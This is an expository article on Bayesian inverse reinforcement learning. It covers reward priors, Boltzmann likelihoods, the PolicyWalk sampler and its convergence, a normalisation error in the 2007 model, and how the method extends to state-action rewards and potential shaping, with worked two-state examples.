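# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: priors over reward functions, and rewards that depend on state and action

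## Background: rewards, demonstrations and Bayes' rule

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from a record of its actions. It starts with a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent might have. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, or to each action taken in that state. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution after each observed choice, raising the probability of reward functions that made the choice likely and lowering the probability of the others. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a reward that depends only on the state. Most later versions let the reward depend on the action too.

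Whether a reward depends on states alone or on both states and actions affects what an observer can learn. Suppose a model of a commuter has only two states, home and office. A reward on states can represent a liking for the office, but not a preference for walking there over driving, because both trips join the same two states. A reward on states and actions can represent either, so an observer has to work out which explains the behaviour.

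### States, actions and values

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) for reaching state s' after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less.

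Here is a very small MDP with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move". "Stay" always keeps the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 2 and 0 for each step in state 1, and γ is 0.5.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It gives each state either one fixed action or a probability for each action. The best policy here is to move when in state 1 and stay when in state 2. Starting from state 2, its discounted return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Starting from state 1, the first reward is 0 and the same rewards follow one step later, so the return is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the expected discounted return from state s when all choices are optimal, so V*(1) = 1 and V*(2) = 2.

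The optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s, whether or not a is a good idea, and choosing optimally from then on:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V*(s')

In state 1, moving gives Q*(1, move) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, while staying delays the reward by a step and gives Q*(1, stay) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The action gap is the difference between the Q* values of two actions in the same state, here 0.5. In state 2, Q*(2, stay) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and Q*(2, move) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the gap is again 0.5.

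Since the best an agent can do in a state is to take the best action there, V*(s) is the largest of the Q*(s,a). Putting this into the formula above gives the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V*(s') ]

For state 1, the equation gives max(0.5 × 1, 0.5 × 2) = 1, the correct value. Although V* appears on both sides, we can solve the equation by guessing zero for both states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The values for states 1 and 2 go from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (0.5, 1.5), then (0.75, 1.75), and approach (1, 2). This is quick with two states but would be slow with a million. The computing time matters a lot later, because an observer usually has to solve this problem to test a candidate reward.

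### Three forms of reward

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists three ways to write the reward. R(s) is the reward for being in a state, R(s,a) is the reward for taking an action in a state, and R(s,a,s') is the reward for a whole transition, including the state where it ends. Each later form includes the one before it as a special case and has more unknowns. With N states and k actions, the three forms have N, Nk and N²k unknowns, or 2, 4 and 8 in the small example.

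The third form turns out to add nothing that an observer of choices could detect, so long as the transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent has to choose before it knows where it will land, so only the average over landing places enters its Q-values. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the reduction as

R(s,a) = Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')

If an action leads with probability 0.3 to a state where the agent receives a reward of 10, and otherwise gives no reward, its expected reward R(s,a) is 0.3 × 10 = 3. A second reward function that is 3 whichever state the agent reaches gives the same R(s,a), the same Q* and the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even complete knowledge of Q* determines R(s,a,s') only up to exactly those changes that preserve its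 average over s'.

This holds only if the transitions are fixed. If the chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the lottery is worth 5 and the flat payment is still worth 3. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward of the third form can fit an agent perfectly in one environment and still have any average in another, for state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the two. Within one environment, though, R(s,a) is general enough, and the choice is between R(s) and R(s,a).

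### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse problem, now called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, an observer must find the reward an agent is optimising, given records of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. In an MDP, the observer knows everything except the reward function R. The observations, called demonstrations, are a list D of state-action pairs. The agent who produced them is called the demonstrator, or the "expert" in many papers.

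In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trace essentially the same problem in control theory to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Arora and Doshi distinguish inverse optimal control more sharply from inverse reinforcement learning. They say it aims to find the rule that maps states to actions and need not recover a reward.

The question has too many answers. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and they called the problem of this set being large degeneracy. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Under that reward every Q-value is zero, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Nonzero rewards can cause the same problem. In the two-state example, "move in 1, stay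 in 2" is optimal for every state reward with R(2) at least as large as R(1), which covers half of all possible pairs of numbers.

Many of the competing reward functions are sensible. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state s1, from which its preferred action leads at random to s1, s2 or s3. The valuable state could be s1, or it could be s2 or s3, with s1 only a way to reach it. More data of the same kind would not help, because all three rewards fit the whole policy and not just a sample from it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 paper with the general point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

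Ng and Russell responded with a tie-breaking rule: among the rewards that fit, they preferred one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This yields a single answer, but the choice among the candidates comes from the rule, not the evidence.

A probability distribution over rewards retains the rival reward functions and also represents the uncertainty that comes from having only a few demonstrations. A system can then act cautiously where the reward functions disagree, or ask for another demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues connect this to Russell's 2019 proposal for beneficial AI, in which a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. On that reading, the prior expresses the machine's initial uncertainty, and the demonstrations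 reduce it.

### From Q-values to choices

To update on a choice, the observer needs the probability of that choice under each candidate reward. If demonstrators never made mistakes, this would be simple: a reward that makes the observed action suboptimal gets probability zero. But people do make mistakes, and one slip would then rule out the true reward for good. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann likelihood, under which better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it with its normalising sum in full:

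P(a|s,R) = exp(α Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(α Q*(s,a'))

The sum runs over all actions available in s and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows the probability of the best action approaches one.

With two actions, a and b, dividing top and bottom by exp(α Q*(s,a)) leaves

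P(a|s,R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)]))

The logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b equals α times the action gap, so it depends only on the difference between the two Q-values. In state 1 of the example the gap is 0.5, so with α = 2 the demonstrator moves with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), about 0.73. With α = 10 the probability is 0.993. Skalse and colleagues define the likelihood using the advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is equivalent because subtracting the same number from every action's Q-value in a state does not change the probabilities.

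Adding 10 to the reward of both states raises every Q-value by 20. Moving from state 1 is then worth 21 and staying is worth 20.5, so the demonstrator still moves 73% of the time, and no number of demonstrations can reveal the added constant. This is the simplest case of potential shaping, a wider family of changes to the reward that leave all action gaps unchanged. Doubling the rewards does change behaviour, because it doubles the gaps, but halving α exactly cancels the effect. An observer who does not know α therefore cannot tell whether the demonstrator has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully, and many papers fix α in advance.

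The normalising sum must stay in the calculation because it depends on R. Without it, adding 10 to both rewards would multiply the apparent likelihood of each choice by e^40, even though the demonstrator's behaviour would not change.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Let P(R) be the prior, the distribution over rewards before any observation. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution afterwards:

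P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The full formula also divides by P(D), the likelihood averaged over the prior, so that the total probability is one. If the demonstrator's choices are independent once the reward is known, P(D|R) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the observed choices. Strictly, it also includes the probability of each transition that followed, but Bajgar and colleagues point out that these factors are the same for every reward and cancel from the posterior.

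Suppose the observer considers only three rewards for the two-state example, gives each a prior probability of one third, and assumes that α is 2. The demonstrator moves when in state 1, and then stays when in state 2.

| Rewards of states 1 and 2 | Probability of "move" in 1 | Probability of "stay" in 2 | Posterior after one choice | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.487 | 0.624 |
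| 1 and 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.179 | 0.084 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.292 |

The all-zero reward is becoming less probable, which could never happen if the observer considered only whether the behaviour was optimal. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, a demonstrator with nothing to gain would choose at random, and this one does not seem to. After ten choices of the same kind, the probability of the all-zero reward falls to about 2%. The noise in the model allows for human error, and it also lets the observer infer from the frequency of mistakes how much the demonstrator had to gain by choosing well, which a perfect demonstrator's behaviour would not reveal.

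Some ambiguity remains. If the observer had included a fourth candidate with rewards of 10 and 11, its likelihood would have matched that of the candidate with rewards of 0 and 1 at every step, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities would always equal the ratio of their prior probabilities. When the demonstrations cannot distinguish two rewards, their relative probability depends only on the prior, so the choice of prior matters much more here than in problems where enough data eventually overwhelms it.

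### Two ways to approximate the posterior

A table can list three candidate rewards, but real problems have a continuum of them, with one dimension for each unknown in the reward. P(D) is then an integral that almost never has a closed form.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this problem by drawing samples. From its current reward, the sampler proposes a nearby one and computes P(D|R)P(R) for both. In the simplest version, it always accepts a proposal with a higher value, and accepts one with a lower value with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. From the first row of the table, it would accept a jump to the all-zero reward with probability 0.292/0.624, or 47%. In the long run, the sampler visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. P(D) cancels from the ratio, so it never has to be computed. The method is slow, however. Bajgar and colleagues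 note that large jumps are mostly rejected, while small ones produce samples that closely resemble each other. Each proposed reward also ordinarily requires solving the Bellman equation again, which may mean solving it thousands of times.

Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions, say Gaussians with adjustable means and variances, and searches for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), the average under q of log(q/p), which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Computing it against the posterior directly would require P(D) again, but minimising it amounts to minimising

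−E_q[log P(D|R)] + KL(q‖P(R))

and both of these terms are free of P(D). The first rewards a q that makes the demonstrations likely, and the second charges it for straying from the prior. Gradient descent can handle this for large neural networks, where MCMC struggles. The price is that the answer can only have a shape the family allows. If the posterior has two separate peaks, one for "the demonstrator values s2" and one for "the demonstrator values s3", a single Gaussian will either settle on one of them or spread itself over the gap between, and no amount of further optimisation will fix that.

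## The first model: Ramachandran and Amir's prior over state rewards

Ramachandran and Amir combined a Boltzmann likelihood, a prior over rewards and an MCMC sampler into a complete method for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The unknown reward is a list R of N numbers, one for each state, with no entry above R_max in absolute value. They intended the posterior for both reward learning, where the reward itself is of interest, and apprenticeship learning, where the observer uses the reward to learn how to act. A poker program that tries to work out an opponent's preference for certain hands is an example of reward learning.

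### Why the reward leaves out actions

Ramachandran and Amir justify state-only rewards by saying that inverse reinforcement learning problems typically offer "limited information about the value of action" and that they want to avoid overfitting.

They don't elaborate, but the worry is easy to reconstruct. If the reward can depend on the action, an observer can explain any choice perfectly by supposing that the demonstrator likes that action in that state, which implies nothing about any other state. If the reward depends only on the state, the observer has to explain a choice by where the action leads, so the same few numbers must account for choices in many states. With 100 states and four actions, a state reward has 100 unknowns and a state-action reward has 400. A demonstrator who passes through only 30 states provides no direct evidence about its choices in the other 70.

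This worry has more force against methods that return one best-fitting reward, because that reward can match accidents in the data without any sign that it has done so. A posterior over 400 unknowns would stay wide wherever there were few demonstrations. The extra unknowns are still a drawback in a Bayesian method, because the answer then depends more on the prior, but that is a reason to choose the prior carefully and not necessarily to ban actions from the reward. The restriction didn't last long. In 2011, Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the prior of the 2007 model as a product over state-action pairs, as though the original had used them.

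### Two assumptions and a missing normaliser

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise its total reward, which excludes an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore. They also assume that it follows a stationary policy, meaning that its rule for choosing actions doesn't change over time or in response to what it has done and seen. An agent that is still learning violates the second assumption, but it can satisfy both once it has finished learning.

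Stationarity allows the observer to multiply the likelihoods of the separate choices. For one choice, Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood as exp(α Q*(s_i,a_i)) / Z_i. For m choices the product is

P(D|R) = (1/Z) exp(α E(D,R)), with E(D,R) = Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i)

They then merge Z with P(D) into a single constant, which they say is hard to compute but unnecessary, since the sampler only uses ratios of densities. This is correct for P(D) but not for Z, because each Z_i is the normalising sum of the Boltzmann likelihood and changes with R.

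The error makes any behaviour count as evidence for uniformly higher rewards. Adding c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ) to every Q-value, which multiplies exp(α E) by exp(αmc/(1−γ)), so the distortion grows with the amount of data. In the normalised form, this extra factor cancels.

The two-state example shows how serious this problem can be. The candidates are now the three rewards considered earlier and a fourth that gives 1 in both states, all equally probable at first. The demonstrator again moves in state 1 and stays in state 2, with α = 2 and γ = 0.5.

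| Rewards of states 1 and 2 | E(D,R) | Posterior without the normaliser | Posterior with the normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 0.117 | 0.483 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.065 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.226 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.226 |

Without the normaliser, the observer concludes with 87% confidence that the demonstrator likes both states equally. The observer also considers the reward of 1 and 0, under which both observed choices were mistakes, about 55 times as probable as the all-zero reward, under which no choice could be a mistake.

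Later authors use the normalised form and usually credit it to the 2007 paper, as do Choi and Kim, and Bajgar and colleagues. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same formula. The 2007 formula for a single choice can fairly be read this way, since it has a separate Z_i. But Ramachandran and Amir use the unnormalised product in their posterior and in the proof that their sampler is fast.

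### Priors for different kinds of problem

When nothing links one state's reward to another's, Ramachandran and Amir draw each R(s) independently from the same distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means assuming no structure without evidence. They offer four such distributions.

An observer with no idea what the rewards are can use the uniform prior, with density

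p(r) = 1/(2R_max) for −R_max ≤ r ≤ R_max

Ramachandran and Amir suggest that an observer who doesn't want to choose R_max could set P(R) = 1 for every possible R. This prior is improper, meaning that its integral is infinite. The posterior is improper too, because the normalised likelihood has the same value at R and R + c for every constant c, so the posterior is constant in that direction. Improper priors are often harmless in other problems, where the data can still produce a posterior with a finite integral. Here, the observer needs either a bound on the rewards or a prior that falls off at large values.

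Many problems have a few states that matter and a large number that don't. For these the authors recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero:

Gaussian: p(r) = exp(−r²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Laplace: p(r) = exp(−|r|/b) / (2b)

The Laplace density has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a reward is within 0.1 of zero is 13% under the Laplace prior and 8% under the Gaussian. The probability that it is more than 3 from zero is 1.4% under the Laplace prior and 0.3% under the Gaussian. The Laplace prior therefore better fits the idea that many rewards are negligible and a few are large.

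For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most others have low ones, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range:

p(r) = 1 / (π √(r(R_max − r))) for 0 < r < R_max

This Beta distribution is symmetric, so it doesn't quite match the description. It gives the top and bottom tenths of the range a probability of 20% each, and an observer using it would expect half of all states to have rewards above R_max/2. A Beta distribution that puts more probability on low rewards would express "few goals" better.

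The Laplace and Beta formulas above differ from the printed ones by constant factors. The printed Laplace density integrates to 2 and the printed Beta density to πR_max, but a probability density should integrate to 1. These errors don't affect the sampler, because the factors don't depend on R and cancel in the ratios it computes.

The paper's last prior gives up independence. It comes from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose neighbouring atoms influence each other:

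P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. Ramachandran and Amir designed this prior for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state in these games is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States with similar lists tend to have similar rewards. For instance, once the agent has picked up the treasure chest, the reward hardly depends on whether the door is locked.

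In the formula as written, a positive value of J, called the coupling, makes neighbouring rewards tend to have opposite signs, so an observer who expects neighbours to be alike needs a negative J. Suppose two neighbouring states can each have a reward of +1 or −1, and H is zero. With J = −0.5 they agree with probability 0.73, and with J = +0.5 they agree with probability 0.27. Physicists commonly write the exponent with a plus sign, which reverses the effect of J's sign. A positive H favours negative rewards. If rewards can be any real number, the product R(s)R(s') can grow without limit and the density has an infinite integral, so this prior also depends on the bound R_max.

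### The most probable reward and Ng and Russell's algorithm

A theorem in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper states that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the posterior mode, the most probable reward, under a Laplace prior. Ramachandran and Amir omit the proof.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out Ng and Russell's problem in full. Among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal and stay within R_max, it selects the one that maximises

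Σ_s margin(s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

The margin in state s is the expected value of the next state after the demonstrator's action, minus the same quantity after the best alternative. The second term penalizes the size of the rewards and tends to set most of them to exactly zero. Zhu and colleagues show that once λ passes a critical value, all the rewards in the solution are zero.

The logarithm of a product of Laplace densities is −Σ|R(s)|/b plus a constant, which has the same form as the penalty in Ng and Russell's objective. Suppose the log-likelihood is α times the sum of the margins when the observed policy is optimal, and minus infinity otherwise. Then, apart from a constant, the log-posterior is α times Ng and Russell's objective with λ = 1/(αb), so the same reward maximizes both. A small b means a firm belief that rewards are close to zero, and corresponds to a heavy penalty.

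However, the 2007 paper uses a different likelihood from that margin-based one, and the difference changes the answer even in the two-state example. Suppose R_max is 1 and the observer knows the policy is "move in 1, stay in 2". Both margins equal R(2) − R(1), so Ng and Russell's objective is 2(R(2) − R(1)) − λ(|R(1)| + |R(2)|). For any λ below 2, the solution is R(1) = −1 and R(2) = 1. For any λ above 2, both rewards are zero.

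With the unnormalised likelihood and one observation of each state, the sum of the two Q-values is R(1) + 3R(2) when R(2) is at least R(1). This sum increases with both rewards, so no choice of α and b can make R(1) negative at the mode. With α = 2 and b = 1, both states have a reward of 1 at the mode. All actions tie under that reward, and Ng and Russell introduced the margin to avoid this kind of uninformative solution.

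Restoring the normaliser brings the two methods closer, but they still differ. The log-likelihood becomes −2 log(1 + exp(−α(R(2) − R(1))/2)). When the difference between the rewards is small, the log-likelihood rises almost linearly with it, as the margin does. When the difference is large, the log-likelihood levels off, because a demonstrator who already chooses correctly nearly every time can't improve much. With α = 2 and b = 2, the most probable difference is log 3, or about 1.1, while Ng and Russell's solution sets the difference to its maximum of 2.

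The size penalty does act as a Laplace prior, as the theorem states, but the full equivalence needs a likelihood built from margins. Choi and Kim later proved a wider set of equivalences by replacing the likelihood with exp(β f(D;R)) and choosing a different f for each existing algorithm. For the version of Ng and Russell's algorithm that uses sampled trajectories, f is the estimated value of the demonstrated behaviour minus the optimal value, and the matching prior is uniform.

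Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean to the mode. They expect the posterior to have several peaks, so the highest one may not represent the whole distribution, and they prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. Computing the mean requires samples from the posterior.

### PolicyWalk

Their sampler, PolicyWalk, adapts the grid walk from Vempala's *Geometric Random Walks* (2005). The walk moves through an N-dimensional space in which each point is a complete reward function, with one coordinate per state. It visits only points whose coordinates are multiples of a step size δ. Each step raises or lowers the reward of one state by δ, so a point has 2N neighbours.

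PolicyWalk avoids most of the work of solving the MDP afresh for each proposed reward by remembering the optimal policy π for the current one. For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards:

V^π = (I − γT^π)^(−1) R

Here T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-state example, the policy "move in 1, stay in 2" gives V(1) = R(1) + R(2) and V(2) = 2R(2). When one reward changes by δ, the values change by δ times one column of the inverse matrix, so the sampler can update them with little arithmetic.

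The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick a random reward R on the grid and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration. This procedure computes the value of a policy, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until nothing improves.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours at random as the proposal R̃, and compute Q^π(s,a) for all states and actions under R̃, keeping π fixed.
3. If some action now beats π's own action in any state, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get a new policy π̃. Otherwise keep π.
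4. Accept R̃, along with its policy, with probability min(1, P(R̃)/P(R)), where P is the unnormalised posterior. Otherwise stay at R.
5. Return to step 2.

Starting policy iteration from the old policy helps because a small change in one reward usually alters the best action in only a few states, if any.

Suppose the current reward is R(1) = 0 and R(2) = 1, with a uniform prior, α = 2 and δ = 0.5, and the sampler proposes raising R(1) to 0.5. Under the current policy, the state values become 1.5 and 2. In state 1, the Q-values are 1.5 for moving and 1.25 for staying. In state 2, they are 2 for staying and 1.75 for moving. The current policy is still optimal, so the sampler doesn't need to run policy iteration. The gap between the two actions' Q-values falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in each state, which lowers the normalised likelihood of the two observed choices from 0.534 to 0.387, so the sampler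 accepts the proposal with probability 0.72. With the unnormalised likelihood it would always accept, because the sum of the observed choices' Q-values rises from 3 to 3.5.

If the walk later reaches R(1) = 1.5 and R(2) = 1, the check in step 3 fails because, under the old policy, staying in state 1 is worth 2.75 and moving is worth only 2.5. A round of policy iteration switches the policy to "stay in 1, move in 2", and the walk continues from there.

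PolicyWalk is still used, though not always on a grid. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies how to choose which demonstrations to request, runs it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses the slope of the posterior to make longer jumps. When every state has its own random reward, the paper instead uses ValueWalk, a faster successor to PolicyWalk.

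### When the walk converges quickly

A random walk is only useful if it reaches its long-run distribution in a reasonable time. Vempala explains that a walk is slow when it has a bottleneck, a division of the space into two parts that the walk is unlikely to cross between. Log-concave densities, whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, are much less prone to bottlenecks because they can't have two separate peaks.

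The posterior here isn't log-concave. Choi and Kim proved that Q* is a convex function of the reward, so α E(D,R), a sum of Q-values, curves upwards. Ramachandran and Amir handle this with a lemma by Applegate and Kannan, which tolerates a departure from concavity of size β but multiplies the bound on the number of steps by e^(2β). For a uniform prior, their proof gives

β = 2αN R_max/(1−γ)

Ramachandran and Amir conclude that if R_max is O(1/N), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/N as the number of states grows, then β stays bounded and PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. The N in β is actually the number of observations, which the proof takes to be one per state. With m observations, R_max would have to be O(1/m), so a longer record makes the condition harder to satisfy. The theorem would still hold with the normaliser restored, because the normalised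 log-likelihood varies by at most 4αγm R_max/(1−γ), which is of the same order.

Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition on R_max "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. They are right about rescaling a reward that has already been inferred, but rescaling the candidate rewards beforehand changes the inference. The likelihood depends only on the product of α and the reward, so dividing all candidate rewards by N while keeping α fixed amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is N times less reliable.

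Suppose there are 100 states with two actions each, α = 2, γ = 0.5, and R_max = 1/100. The largest possible action gap is then 2γR_max/(1−γ) = 0.02. Even under the most favourable reward the prior allows, the demonstrator picks the better action with probability only 0.51. After 100 correct choices, that reward is at most about seven times as likely to have produced the data as the all-zero reward. The walk mixes quickly because the posterior is nearly as flat as the prior. Multiplying the mean by 100 at the end restores its size, but it also multiplies the sampling error by 100 and doesn't recover the evidence lost because αR was small.

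The observer could compensate by raising α to 200. The posterior would then be an exact scaled copy of the original, but β would also return to its original value of 800, and the bound would contain a factor of e^1600. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling only when the demonstrations carry little information per choice, so it gives no general guarantee for demonstrators who choose well. PolicyWalk could still be fast in those cases, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of steps.

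### Experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with between 10 and 1000 states, drawing the true rewards independently from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One learned its policy by Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, and they controlled its learning rate so that it came close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised its reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than it needed to plan perfectly. PolicyWalk used a uniform prior, which didn't match the Gaussian distribution of the true rewards.

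Ramachandran and Amir measured the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the value lost, under the true reward, by following the best policy for the estimated reward. In their plots, the Bayesian method had lower losses on both measures and with both demonstrators.

The comparison of reward distances is somewhat biased towards the Bayesian method, because the posterior mean minimises expected squared error. Ng and Russell's objective instead tends to push some rewards to the edge of the permitted range, as it did in the two-state example. Their algorithm also assumes an optimal demonstrator, and neither demonstrator here was optimal. The policy losses are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on the scale of the estimated reward and they measure something a user would care about.

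Ramachandran and Amir also tested whether the posterior was accurate as a distribution. For an MDP with 16 states, they collected generated rewards that had led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted the rewards of two arbitrary states alongside samples from PolicyWalk. The two clouds of points look alike, and Ramachandran and Amir judge them to be very close. This kind of check is valuable, but it covers the rewards of two states in one small problem and relies on comparison by eye.

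For the adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir filled dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior gave clearly smaller errors in the estimated reward. Information about which states resemble each other improved the estimate without additional demonstrations.

In his doctoral thesis, *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Ramachandran reports further applications to computer games and robot manipulation. He says the method differs from its rivals in aiming to recover the reward accurately, and not only the policy derived from it. The random-MDP experiments support that claim only for demonstrators whose rewards depend on states alone, because Ramachandran and Amir generated every true reward that way. The experiments don't show how well the method would work if the reward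 also depended on the action.

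## The same problem with action-dependent rewards: a two-state example

Ramachandran and Amir's model needs only a few changes to let the reward depend on the action. The table lists them for an MDP with N states and k actions. E_a[V*(s')] is the expected value of the next state after action a.

| | State-only reward | State-action reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown numbers | N | Nk |
| Independent prior | product of P(R(s)) over states | product of P(R(s,a)) over state-action pairs |
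| Bellman equation | V*(s) = R(s) + γ max_a E_a[V*(s')] | V*(s) = max_a (R(s,a) + γ E_a[V*(s')]) |
| Gap between actions a and b | γ(E_a[V*(s')] − E_b[V*(s')]) | R(s,a) − R(s,b) + γ(E_a[V*(s')] − E_b[V*(s')]) |
| Values under a fixed policy π | (I − γT^π)^(−1) R | (I − γT^π)^(−1) R^π, with R^π(s) = R(s,π(s)) |
| Neighbours of a point on PolicyWalk's grid | 2N | 2Nk |

The Boltzmann likelihood is still the same function of Q*, but the action gap is made up differently. A state-only reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels from the gap, and the observer can learn from a choice only where the demonstrator wants to go. With a state-action reward, the gap is the sum of a difference in immediate rewards and a difference in expected future rewards, and the observer sees only that sum.

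The larger model can fit any Boltzmann policy exactly. If a table of Q-values produces the observed probabilities, and V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s, then R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE_a[V(s')] is a reward with exactly those optimal Q-values. A state-only reward can produce the same table only if this formula gives the same number for every action in a state, which it doesn't for most tables.

Independence is also a stronger assumption when rewards depend on actions as well as states. Under the product prior, the rewards of two actions in the same state are no more alike than the rewards of two actions in different states. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present this prior as the standard Bayesian one, as Choi and Kim do.

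PolicyWalk carries over to action-dependent rewards, with each step now changing the reward of one state-action pair. Many steps take less computation. If the current policy π doesn't take that action, π's values stay the same and only one Q-value changes, so the sampler only has to check whether the action now has a higher Q-value than π's choice. With four actions, three quarters of all proposals are of this kind. But there are also more unknown rewards, and the lemma behind Ramachandran and Amir's convergence theorem bounds the number of steps by a multiple of the square of the number of unknowns. With four actions, the bound is 16 times larger if R_max and the number of observations stay the same.

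The grid may not be worth keeping. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) ran the 2007 method for comparison and found that restricting the sampler to a grid brought no improvement over ordinary accept-or-reject sampling. The starting point mattered more, and starting from Ng and Russell's solution generally worked best. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's own model, an early Bayesian one, lets the reward depend on both state and action and gives α a prior instead of fixing it. They also criticise the 2007 likelihood, which they write without its normaliser, as an "ad hoc choice".

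### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how to add rewards to a task without changing which policies are optimal. Designers add rewards to help an agent learn faster, but poorly chosen rewards can lead it to learn the wrong policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, retells a case from Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

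The remedy is to assign each state a potential Φ(s) and to add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Riding away then costs what riding back would earn, apart from discounting. Writing c for −Φ and averaging over the next state gives the form that suits state-action rewards:

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a]

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms sum to c(s_0) − γc(s_1) + γc(s_1) − γ²c(s_2) + …, which simplifies to c(s_0). The agent's choices can't affect c(s_0), because s_0 is the starting state.

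Preserving the optimal policy isn't quite enough for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, because the Boltzmann likelihood depends on the action gaps. The proof therefore has to show that these stay the same. Let V* be the optimal value under R, and try V* + c as the optimal value under R'. The right-hand side of the new Bellman equation is

max_a { R(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a] + γE[V*(s') + c(s')|s,a] }

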